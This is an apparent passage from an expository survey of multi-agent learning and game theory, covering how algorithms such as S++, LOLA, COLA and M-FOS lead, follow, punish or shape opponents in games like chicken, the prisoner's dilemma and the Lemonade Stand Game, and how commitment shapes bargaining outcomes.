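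Knobbout and Vreeswijk argue that an algorithm loses practically nothing from a teaching phase in an infinite game. In a finite match, the phase can use up much of the available time. They support the algorithm with proofs and worked examples such as battle of the sexes, but they don't test it in a tournament. They also exclude games such as matching pennies, where teaching a single action earns less than playing safe.

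### Choosing among many strategies

MetaStrategy and the algorithm by Knobbout and Vreeswijk each try one way of leading and never return to it after giving it up. Crandall designed S++ to keep choosing among many strategies, called experts. In the prisoner's dilemma, four of its experts lead and eight follow. Each leading expert has its own target, such as mutual cooperation or taking turns defecting. If the opponent gains by departing from the target, the expert punishes it until it has lost that gain and a little more. Six of the followers each go along with one target, one learns a best response, and one plays to guarantee the security level.

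S++ estimates each expert's potential, which for a leading expert is the payoff it would get if the opponent played a best response. It also keeps an aspiration level, which starts at the highest potential of any expert. After an expert has played for τ rounds with an average payoff of r, the level changes as follows:

new aspiration = 0.99^τ · old aspiration + (1 − 0.99^τ) · r

S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration. It keeps the current expert if that expert's payoff meets the aspiration, and otherwise may pick another at random. It therefore tries ambitious experts first and turns to modest ones after the ambitious ones fail.

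In Crandall's version of chicken, both players get 0.84 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.33. Suppose two copies of S++ start with an aspiration of 1 and both insist. After 18 rounds, their aspirations have fallen below 0.84, and experts that aim at mutual yielding become available. Two copies of MetaStrategy would insist for thousands of rounds and then settle on unequal roles.

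Against Bully, the most S++ can get in this game is 0.33, and its aspiration falls until that payoff is enough. A safety rule also makes S++ play maximin, which in chicken means yielding, if its total payoff falls more than 100 points below what its security level would have given. If S++ got 0 in every round, this would happen after about 300 rounds.

Starting with high demands can slow an algorithm down against a leader that will never accept them. Crandall gave the same aspiration filter to EEE, another algorithm that chooses among experts. The original EEE did better against Bully in the first 100 rounds, because the filtered version took longer to consider the modest expert that worked best. In most other cases the filter helped, because it reduced the number of experts an algorithm tried early on, which made its behaviour easier for opponents to predict and adapt to.

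Having several targets also helps when an algorithm has wrong estimates of the opponent's payoffs. Crandall added random errors to these estimates. Bully and Godfather did much worse, as did two algorithms called Manipulator, which start as Bully or Godfather and switch to a learned best response if their payoffs are too low. S++ did only slightly worse. A target based on wrong payoffs may offer the opponent nothing, but S++ can try another.

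### What a good choice of role means

To judge how well an algorithm chooses among its experts, Crandall measures "disappointment", which is the payoff the algorithm would have got by following its best expert from the start, minus the payoff it actually got. Disappointment accounts for how the opponent would have responded, whereas the usual measure, regret, treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Against tit-for-tat in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating earns 0.60 per round and always defecting earns 0.24. Yet always defecting has no regret, because defecting is the best response to each of tit-for-tat's moves if those moves are fixed.

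*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) measures regret by comparing a player's payoff with the best it could have earned if all players could respond to the history of play. In games such as the stag hunt, algorithms that minimise this kind of regret can reach more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against every opponent. Crandall describes an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates for 100 rounds and then keeps cooperating only if the player's first 100 moves match a secret sequence. An expert that happened to play this sequence and then always defected would earn almost the maximum payoff, but the algorithm cannot know to follow that expert.

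An algorithm faces a related problem in deciding when to stop searching. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) shows that an algorithm that eventually settles on one expert may miss a larger payoff elsewhere. But one that never settles may do badly with a partner that rewards an expert only after more consecutive rounds than the algorithm ever spends on one. It is also hard to decide when to give up bullying, because the opponent might have yielded just after any deadline.

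### Preventing bad behaviour instead of punishing it

Leading by punishment fails if the opponent can't connect the punishment with what it did, as with Littman and Stone's memoryless learner. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, Crandall (2014) adds a preventative expert called Bouncer. It predicts the opponent's next move and chooses the action that keeps the players' long-run payoffs as equal as possible, even if this lowers its own payoff. An opponent then has little to gain by deviating.

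The new algorithm, MEGA-S++, chooses among leading, following and preventative experts in games where each round consists of many moves. In one of these games, two players share a limited supply of electricity. Player 1 can complete a task worth 20.2 points only if player 2 gives up one worth 5.7. Player 2 has enough power for a task worth 22.2 points only if player 1 doesn't run a particular 7-point task too early in the day. Two copies of a regret-minimising learner earned an average of 17.6 points per day, while two copies of MEGA-S++ earned 32.2.

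Over 500 rounds, MEGA-S++ had the highest average payoff in all three games that Crandall tested. On its own, Bouncer came last of ten in the electricity game but second in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the electricity game, MEGA-S++ relied mostly on a follower and on a leader that aimed at a fair split, so its success there is little evidence for or against the value of prevention.

### Three lemonade sellers

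With three players, an algorithm also has to decide whom to lead or follow. In the Lemonade Stand Game, three sellers each choose one of twelve spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. Customers go to the nearest stand, and each seller earns the number of spots to its neighbour on one side plus the number on the other. In an example from *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011), Alice at 3 o'clock, Candy at 6 and Bob at 10 earn 8, 7 and 9. If two sellers share a spot, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three share a spot, each gets 8. The total is always 24, and the game lasts 100 days.

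Two sellers who set up opposite each other hold the third to 6 and share the other 18. They can't talk, so one of them usually has to stay put while the other moves to the opposite spot. Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues call the first strategy Stick and the second Follow in *EA2*. The table gives each strategy's average payoff against different pairs of opponents, including players that choose a spot at random.

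| Opponents | Stick earns | Follow earns |
|---|---|---|
| One Stick, one Follow | 7.5 | 6 |
| One Stick, one random | 8 | 9 |
| One Follow, one random | 9 | 8 |
| Two Stick | 8 | 9 |
| Two Follow | 12 | 8 |
| Two random | 8 | 8 |

Staying put is a form of leading, but here the followers risk a collision. If two of them follow the same seller, they arrive at the same spot and get 6 each, while the seller they followed gets 12. A seller that stays put against another Stick player and a Follow player has an even chance of being followed, so it averages 7.5.

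Sykulski and colleagues' program, EA2, won the first competition. It measured how far each opponent moved from one day to the next, and how far that opponent set up from the spot opposite another player's previous position. It gave recent days more weight. An opponent that hardly moved resembled Stick, and one that kept setting up opposite another player's previous position resembled Follow. EA2 used these measures to choose a partner and decide whether to stay or follow. Against pure examples of the types, it earned as much as the better of Stick and Follow in every row of the table.

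Nine teams entered each of the first two competitions. Two programs were opposite each other in 67.6 per cent of rounds in the first and 96.7 per cent in the second, compared with about 22.9 per cent for random play. Counting only those rounds would not have changed the rankings. Before the first competition, Zinkevich told the teams that a program that never moved had beaten several sophisticated ones in his trials. So even a fixed leader can do very well if the others learn to cooperate with it.

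EA2's approach was less successful in later versions of the game. In *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, Chapman concludes from the team's early success and later failure that an opponent model's predictive accuracy matters more than its realism or precision.

### The price of being ready to yield

An algorithm that yields when leading fails can settle a clash with its own copy, but it also lets a fixed Bully lead. The table shows how much this matters in Littman and Stone's version of chicken, giving each row player's average payoff once the roles are settled. A "switcher" insists on leading until it finds that the opponent won't yield, then follows. When two switchers meet, chance decides which one leads.

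| | Against Bully | Against switcher | Against follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Switcher | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Follower | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A switcher never does worse than a follower, and it does better unless the opponent is Bully. Switchers should therefore replace followers in a population whose members copy successful strategies. But in a population of Bullies and switchers, Bullies still do better than switchers as long as Bullies make up less than two thirds, the same threshold as with followers.

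The delay before a switcher yields has little effect on the break-even share of Bullies. With the settings described above, MetaStrategy resists a fixed Bully for about 30,000 of 100,000 rounds on average, while two copies clash for about 20,000. Counting every round lowers the break-even share only from 67 to about 61 per cent. A better agreement between copies would lower it further. If two copies of an algorithm like S++ both yielded and got 3 each, but still gave in to Bully, the share would be 50 per cent.

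Longer resistance could remove the reward for bullying. Suppose switchers recognised their own copies and settled with them at once, but resisted Bully for 40 per cent of each match. Bully would then average 2.5 against a switcher, no more than another switcher gets. The switcher would score 0.2 less per round than if it had yielded immediately, and it could never recover this loss because Bully doesn't learn. Later players would benefit if designers stopped using Bully. Switchers would also need a reliable way to recognise one another, since resisting their own copies would bring back the clashes that switching was meant to avoid.

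### Punishment that costs less

Resistance makes more sense against an opponent that can learn from it, especially if it costs the punisher little. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a punishment that keeps the opponent's payoff at or below a chosen cap, θ. Among all strategies that do this, the punisher picks the one that earns it the most when the opponent plays a best response:

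maximise V_A(π, BR(π)) subject to V_B(π, BR(π)) ≤ θ

Here π is the punisher's strategy, BR(π) is the opponent's best response, and V_A and V_B are the punisher's and the opponent's payoffs. Without a cap, this is ordinary Stackelberg leadership. Godfather, by contrast, always pushes the opponent down to its security level, no matter how much this lowers Godfather's own payoff.

Battle of the sexes shows the difference. Suppose players A and B take turns choosing the film and average 1.5 each, until B refuses to go to A's favourite. Godfather's random punishment would hold B to 2/3, but A would get at most 1.33. If A instead caps B's payoff at 1, A goes to its own favourite every time. B's best response is to join A, which gives A 2 and B 1. B got more from taking turns, so it has a reason to go back to doing that.

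Cooper and colleagues tested the idea on the problem of people bullying self-driving cars. A cautious car backs off to avoid a collision, so a driver can take its right of way. In their online game, a person and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side.

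With 18 people, the car always gave way when forced to. With another 37, it also gave way at first, but in the next round it punished the driver by crossing the bridge slowly, so that the driver could earn no more than 2 cents. It then cooperated again if the driver had respected the right of way. In the researchers' simplified model of the game, crossing first instead of second was worth about 2 cents to the driver, so a round of punishment cost the driver far more than bullying gained. Blocking the bridge indefinitely would have been the harshest punishment, but it would also have kept the car from crossing.

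About 15 per cent of people in each group never bullied the car. Among the others, none of the 16 with the cautious car stopped after bullying it once, but 14 of the 31 who faced punishment did. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). Leaving out the people who never bullied doesn't bias the comparison, since both cars behaved identically until someone did.

Still, 17 of the 31 bullied the car again after being punished. The punishing car also sounded its horn while someone was bullying it and throughout each round of punishment. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the horn from that of the lost money. The researchers found that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. Survey answers suggest that the punishment affected people's decisions more than the horn did, but the horn probably helped them connect the punishment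 with their bullying.

The method works only if the opponent changes its behaviour when punished. A fixed Bully would keep forcing its way onto the bridge. The method also does not settle a dispute between two punishers. If both players in battle of the sexes punished each other with a cap of 1, each would go to its own favourite film and get 0, as two Bullies do.

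## What happens when both agents learn to steer the other's learning?

The leaders described so far follow rules their designers wrote in advance. A leader can also learn, adjusting its own strategy so that the opponent learns to act in ways that benefit the leader. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate the learning of the other players. Shaping works well against a follower. When both players do it, the results range from steady cooperation to a crash in most rounds.

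### The extra term in LOLA

The best-known shaping method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It builds on a plain learner, which they call "naive". Each player's strategy is a list of numbers, θ₁ for player 1 and θ₂ for player 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the list has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. If V₁ is player 1's expected total payoff, the plain learner repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

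θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the step size. The plain learner treats θ₂ as fixed, so it is a follower. LOLA instead predicts that the opponent is about to take a plain step of its own, Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after that step. Since the opponent's step depends on θ₁, player 1 can influence it. This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

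The first factor in brackets is what player 1 gains when the opponent's strategy changes. The second is how much a change in player 1's strategy alters the direction in which the opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, if player 1 becomes more likely to return cooperation, the opponent's payoff from cooperating rises. The opponent then learns to cooperate more, which benefits player 1, but a plain learner ignores this benefit.

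Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. Over 50 training runs, two plain learners averaged −1.98 and two LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the plain learners.

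LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs and exact strategy, but a second version estimates the strategy from the opponent's moves. Both versions were tested in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. If one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Pairs of LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time with full information and about 60 per cent of the time with estimated strategies. Plain learners took any coin they could reach.

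### Two LOLA learners in chicken

When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a plain learner. This mistake did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that it was disastrous in chicken. In their version of chicken, both players get 0 if both swerve and −100 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. The table shows the average payoff per round to the player named first, using results from Foerster and colleagues for the prisoner's dilemma and from Lu and colleagues for chicken.

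| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain against plain | −1.99 | 0.00 |
| LOLA against plain | −1.28 | 0.94 |
| Plain against LOLA | −1.54 | −0.97 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −85.96 |

In this version of chicken, the two players' payoffs add up to −200 if they crash and zero otherwise. An average payoff of −85.96 each therefore means that two LOLA learners crashed about 86 per cent of the time.

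By the break-even formula, LOLA is always the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, since it outscores plain learning by 0.71 against a plain learner and by 0.50 against a LOLA learner. In chicken, it gains 0.94 against a plain learner but loses about 85 against another LOLA learner, so it is the better choice only while LOLA learners make up less than about 1 per cent of the population.

A single round of chicken is simple enough to follow by hand. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go straight. Player 1's expected payoff is then p − q − 100pq. A plain learner raises p if 1 − 100q is positive, so it backs off whenever the opponent goes straight more than 1 per cent of the time. A LOLA learner that maximises its payoff after the opponent's predicted step uses this slope instead:

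1 − 100q + 20,000ηp

The last term is always positive, and it grows with p. The more likely a player is to go straight, the more strongly it expects the opponent to back off, and the more it gains by raising that probability further. If both players start at 0.5 and the predicted and actual step sizes are both 0.008, their probabilities of going straight change as follows.

| Pairing | Start | After one step | After two steps |
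|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain learners | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.11 and 0.11 | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| LOLA and a plain learner | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.11 | 1 and 0 |
| Two LOLA learners | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 |

Each LOLA learner predicts that its opponent will drop to 0.11. This is exactly right for a plain learner, but another LOLA learner rises to 0.75 instead, and the next prediction repeats the error. LOLA observes the opponent's new strategy, but its rule doesn't compare it with the earlier prediction. LOLA ends up in the same clash as Bully, even though it is more responsive.

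In this example, two LOLA learners that start with equal probabilities always push towards a crash when η, the length of the predicted step, is above 0.005. When η is much smaller, they both back off, as plain learners do.

An obvious response to LOLA is to assume that the opponent uses it too. Foerster and colleagues tested this "second-order" version in the prisoner's dilemma. It scored −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA learner, which scored −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA learners playing each other, so a player facing LOLA had no reason to add the extra level of prediction. The researchers left open whether an opponent using a different search method could exploit LOLA.

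### The tandem game

The clearest example of two shapers harming each other is a game from Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but two forward pushes work against each other. Their losses, which each tries to make as small as possible, are

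L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

A plain learner stops changing its force once x + y = 1. If the riders share the effort equally, each pushes with a force of 1/2 and has a loss of 0. With any other split, one rider gains what the other loses.

A LOLA learner doesn't stop there. Let α be the step size for both players. If rider 1 pushes one unit harder, it expects rider 2's next step to ease off by 2α. Each unit of easing lowers rider 1's loss by 2, so the extra push seems to bring a benefit of 4α. Rider 2 makes the same calculation, and both push harder until

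x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

With α at 0.1, the total force is 4/3. If the riders share it equally, each rider's loss is (4/3)² − 4/3 = 4/9. The LOLA pairs in Letcher and colleagues' 300 training runs averaged the same loss. With α at 0.2, the formula gives a total force of 3 and a loss of 6 each. A smaller α reduces the loss but slows learning.

The same behaviour greatly benefits LOLA against a plain learner. With α at 0.1, LOLA increases its force as long as the total is below 4/3, while the plain learner reduces its force whenever the total is above 1. The total settles at 1.125. From then on, LOLA adds 0.025 to its force at every step and the plain learner reduces its force by the same amount, so LOLA's loss falls by 0.05 per step and the plain learner's rises by 0.05 for as long as they keep learning.

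Letcher and colleagues call LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because each rider pushes, expecting the other to comply. This clash is easy to miss, unlike the one in chicken, because both riders settle on a strategy and neither tries to change it.

### Shaping less as the players settle

Letcher and colleagues first considered removing the shaping term, which gives an older method called LookAhead. LookAhead predicts the opponent's next step but treats it as something the player can't influence. Two LookAhead riders stay at x + y = 1 because the predicted step there is zero. But in the prisoner's dilemma LookAhead mostly defects, because it lacks the term that gave a player reason to teach its opponent to cooperate.

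Their own method, stable opponent shaping or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. Two rules limit this number:

- The shaping term must never turn the players' combined step against the direction that LookAhead would take.
- When the players' ordinary slopes are small, which means they are close to settling, the multiplier shrinks with the square of the slopes.

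SOS therefore steers the other learner at full strength early on and hardly at all near a point where plain learners would settle. In the tandem game, pairs of SOS learners reached x + y = 1 and an average loss of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, they played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA pairs did. Letcher and colleagues proved that with small enough steps, SOS can settle only where plain learners would.

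SOS still assumes that the opponent is a plain learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) point this out in *COLA* and report that SOS agents crash in the game of chicken when their predicted steps are long. SOS reduces the pressure on the opponent but keeps the false assumption that causes it.

### Predicting the opponent correctly

COLA, or consistent LOLA, tries to correct LOLA's belief about its opponent. Assuming a LOLA opponent isn't enough, because the opponent may be assuming the same. Adding more levels of assumption repeats the problem, and in some games the resulting sequence of updates never converges. Suppose the riders in the tandem game are at x + y = 1 and α is 1. A plain learner doesn't change its force, and a LOLA learner increases it by 4. A learner that expects a LOLA opponent increases it by 12, and one that expects that kind of learner increases it by 28. With shorter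 predicted steps, the sequence converges in this game.

COLA avoids the sequence by training two neural networks, one for each player's next step, until the steps fit together. If f₁ and f₂ are the steps, they must satisfy

f₁ = −α · ∂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁ and f₂ = −α · ∂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Each player then predicts the step the other actually takes. Willi and colleagues proved that removing LOLA's false assumption isn't enough to fix its trouble in the tandem game, though researchers had suspected that the assumption was the cause. With α = 1, both conditions hold if each rider changes its force by (2 − x − y)/2. Each rider then correctly expects that adding one unit of force will make the other ease off by half a unit. They stop adjusting at x + y = 2, where each has a loss of 2 instead of 0 if they share the force equally.

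So two agents that try to shape each other's learning can clash even when they understand each other perfectly. Each correctly treats its own actions as a way to influence the other, but the other has the same influence and uses it too.

COLA did better in other games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either equally or $8 to $2 in its own favour, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the unequal split. A plain learner in the second role learns to accept the $2 because it is better than nothing. A shaper has a reason to refuse, because refusing makes unequal offers less profitable for a proposer that is still learning. COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the equal split with long predicted steps. Every method reached the unequal split when the steps were short. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA pairs came close to the best joint payoff,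 again only with long predicted steps.

In chicken, COLA swerved, and so did a version of LOLA that calculates the effect of the predicted step exactly. The usual version, which uses a linear approximation, crashed. Lu and colleagues describe their LOLA by the exact formula and use the same payoffs, but it crashed most of the time. The conflict may come from differences in the learning rates or starting strategies, so neither result establishes how LOLA behaves in chicken in general.

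### Learning to shape by trial and error

Lu and colleagues' method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), makes no assumption about how the opponent learns. It treats the whole learning process as a game in itself. In the matrix games, M-FOS makes each move by looking at both players' current strategies and choosing a new one for itself, after which the opponent updates its own. It makes 100 such moves in a row and learns by trial and error which sequences earn the most in total. LOLA looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan such a long sequence.

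The table gives average payoffs per round, with M-FOS first.

| M-FOS against | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | 0.97 and −1.03 |
| LOLA | −0.73 and −2.09 | −0.94 and 0.87 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 each | −0.01 each |

Against the plain learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between outright defection and a strategy resembling extortion. The learner ends up with less than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting, because it adjusts its strategy in steps too small to keep up. When Lu and colleagues replaced the learner with an opponent that finds its best response to each new M-FOS strategy, M-FOS settled on something close to ordinary extortion and averaged −0.71.

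Whether M-FOS exploits LOLA or cooperates with it in the prisoner's dilemma can depend on how M-FOS searches for a strategy. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each pairing. Its score of −0.73 against LOLA comes from a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variants. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is almost full mutual cooperation.

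### Which opponents a shaper trains with

Two M-FOS learners cooperated in both games, mostly by playing tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and by swerving in chicken. To get this result, Lu and colleagues had to control whom the learners trained with, because two learners that train only with each other from the start can reach very different outcomes depending on their random initial settings. Each M-FOS learner trained only with plain learners at first, and the researchers slowly replaced all of these with other M-FOS learners.

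The mix of training partners affects the outcome as well as stability. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) summarises the two versions of M-FOS: training against plain learners commonly produces an exploiter, while training against another shaper produces reciprocity. A shaper trained only against plain learners has never faced an opponent that tries to shape it in return.

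In the Coin Game, M-FOS saw only the results of the opponent's past moves. It scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS learners scored 20.56 each, and two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. As with LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, shaping gives a higher score against either type of opponent, and a population of shapers does better than one of plain learners.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of opponent, so the agent that exploited plain learners was not the one that cooperated with another M-FOS learner. These scores therefore differ from the tournament results for Bully, which show how a single algorithm performed against unfamiliar opponents. The scores also don't cover play between M-FOS learners from different training runs.

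In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, such a meeting might go well, because mutual cooperation is an obvious target that treats both players alike. Battle of the sexes has no such target in a single round. One pair might learn to always go to film A, another to always go to film B, and a third to alternate. Each pair would look fully cooperative in its own training, but a player from the first pair and one from the second could go to different films every time. If they had also learned to punish departures from their own pair's arrangement, they would be like two Godfathers with different targets. Testing agents only with their training partners can't reveal this problem.

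### Who settles on a course first

M-FOS did badly against LOLA in chicken because LOLA could commit first. Against most random strategies, LOLA goes straight with high probability after its first update. M-FOS had to begin with a random strategy, so LOLA was already committed by the time M-FOS could choose one. M-FOS then swerved, as a sensible follower would, for a payoff of −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its initial strategy as well, it could commit first, which was enough to reverse the result, with payoffs of 0.5 for M-FOS and −1.5 for LOLA.

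Learning speed can also determine which agent leads. The usual view is that the slower learner leads, as in the Red King effect. Knobbout and Vreeswijk apply this idea to WoLF ("win or learn fast"), a method that lowers its learning rate when it is doing well and raises it when it is doing badly. The change in learning rate is enough to switch its role, so in their terms it teaches while winning and follows while losing.

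The opposite can happen when neither player has settled on a strategy. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, paired two kinds of learner in battle of the sexes. The first was a no-regret learner that gives an action less weight the more that action has lost. The second also meets a stricter standard called no-swap-regret, which means that in the long run it couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. It runs one copy of the first learner for each action and divides the feedback among them, so with two actions it learns about half as fast.

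In this version of the game, a player gets 1 if both go to its favourite film, 0.1 if both go to the other's favourite, and 0 if they go to different films. Over 100 matches of 1,000 rounds each, the faster learner averaged 0.70 per round and the slower one 0.36. These payoffs imply that they met at the faster learner's favourite film in about 67 per cent of rounds and at the slower learner's in about 29 per cent.

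Both learners begin by choosing at random. The faster one finds its preferred action first and soon plays almost nothing else. By then the slower one is still undecided, and its best response is to go along with that action. Xu and colleagues add that this wouldn't happen if both players started out strongly committed to their own favourites. In that case, the faster learner would presumably give in first.

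To check whether speed explained the advantage, Xu and colleagues raised the slower algorithm's learning rate. Over 1,000 matches, the two then got 0.53 and 0.55, so almost all of the advantage disappeared. The stricter guarantee gave no benefit of its own in this game.

The faster learner also earned more in their second-price auctions, where both bidders valued the item at 1 and the winner paid the loser's bid. Before the correction for speed, the faster algorithm earned 0.41 per round and the slower one 0.01. The correction overshot in this game, where bidders had about 20 possible bids, so the formerly slower algorithm became the faster one. It then earned 0.16 and the other 0.03. But being first works differently here, because bidding one's full value is the best policy whatever the opponent does. The faster bidder gains by discovering that policy early, and the slower one loses nothing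 further by discovering it too.

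## Why would well-informed agents commit to incompatible demands?

Two Bullies clash because each ignores the other, and two LOLA learners clash because each mispredicts the other's next step. If two players are well informed, one of them should give way, because in chicken a player who knows that the opponent will insist gets 1.5 by yielding and only 1 by insisting. Yet unions and employers end up in strikes even when both know what a strike costs. Most economic explanations assume that the parties understand the game perfectly but are unsure of one thing, such as whether the other side can still back down.

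### Giving up the freedom to yield

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay and a 1960 book that a bargainer can gain by losing the ability to retreat. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote his example of a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade their members that management can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials could then lose their positions if they accepted $1.60. If management understands this, it has to choose between paying about $2 and having no agreement.

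The tactic works only if the opponent sees the commitment and can still give way. If management has meanwhile promised its shareholders never to pay more than $1.60, neither side can give way. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) notes this risk when several parties commit simultaneously or without knowing what the others have done. Schelling's argument explains why a union would commit, but a union that expects management to do the same seems to have good reason not to.

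### Commitments that may fail

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, gave the first formal model in which both sides take the risk. His bargainers make their demands before they know the penalty for backing down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model in a simpler form. Two players divide a pie of size 1 and announce demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player privately learns its penalty for backing down, which is larger than the whole pie with probability q and zero otherwise. If only one player backs down, it gets what the other's demand left for it. If both back down, each gets what the other's demand left for it plus half of the remainder. If neither does, both get nothing.

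Suppose each player is stuck with probability 0.4 and both plan to demand half. One of them can do better by demanding 0.75 instead. The table shows what this player gets, and what each player gets if both demand 0.7.

| Who is stuck | Chance | Demanding 0.75 against 0.5 | Both demanding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Only this player | 24% | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Only the other player | 24% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
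| Both | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.525 | 0.42 |

The greedy demand raises the player's average from 0.5 to 0.525, so an agreement to split the pie evenly is not stable. Dutta proves that when q is below one half, no other compatible pair of demands is stable either. Every equilibrium then includes some risk of disagreement. In one such equilibrium, both players demand 0.7, do worse than with an even split, and lose the whole pie 16 per cent of the time.

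When q is above one half, disagreement is no longer inevitable, but it can still happen in equilibrium. With q at 0.9, both players can demand 0.95 and lose the pie 81 per cent of the time. Each averages only 0.095, but that is more than the 0.05 a player would get by asking for what the other's demand leaves.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a harsher result by assuming that chance alone determines whether a commitment holds. In a simple version of their argument, each player either tries to commit to the whole pie or waits. An attempt holds with probability 0.4, an uncommitted player gives in to a committed one, and two uncommitted players split the pie evenly. The row player's average payoffs are as follows.

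| | Other attempts | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players attempt to commit and end up with less than if both had waited. Against an opponent that also attempts, a player gains from its own attempt only when that attempt holds and the other fails. The expected gain is q(1 − q)/2, or 0.12 here, so both players attempt as long as the payoff deducted for attempting is smaller than that.

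If commitments never fail, the gain disappears, because the second player to commit only turns a loss into a disaster for both. If committing also lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the game becomes a form of chicken. Either one player commits and takes everything while the other waits, or both randomise. Randomising is very bad for both when the reduction is small. With a reduction of 0.01, each player commits with probability 0.98 and they clash 96 per cent of the time. Reliable commitments make it possible to avoid a clash, but only if the players have some way of knowing which of them should commit.

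### When moderation pays

Dutta objects that a commitment's chance of success should depend on how much the player has demanded. A player offered almost nothing has little reason to back down, so a greedy demand makes the opponent more stubborn. The models above leave this out because in them a player who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole pie.

In Dutta's own model, the cost can take any value in between, and both players learn it, with a little error, after making their demands. Suppose they face the same cost and have demanded 0.8 and 0.7. The player who asked for 0.8 gets 0.3 by conceding, while the other gets only 0.2. If conceding costs 0.25, only the greedier player gains by it. At lower costs either might concede, but because they are slightly uncertain about the cost, the greedier player still gives way. Each therefore wants to ask for a little less than the other,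 and Dutta shows that this rules out disagreement when the players choose definite demands. When the two costs are independent, disagreement disappears only if high costs are likely enough.

Dutta has in mind political disputes in which leaders announce demands and then find out how much their supporters care. In 2011, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose far more by retreating, and the government backed down.

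How long commitments last also matters. Miettinen and Perea let both sides commit before every round of bargaining, but only for that round. The proposer has no reason to commit, because it will see the responder's commitment before making an offer. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would concede rather than wait another round. They agree at once, and the responder gets slightly more. If a payoff one round later is worth 90 per cent as much, and there are many possible rounds and tiny commitment costs, the responder gets about 0.53 and the proposer about 0.47.

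Tatur finds a similar effect in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*. As both players' power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal bargaining power. The standard Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains.

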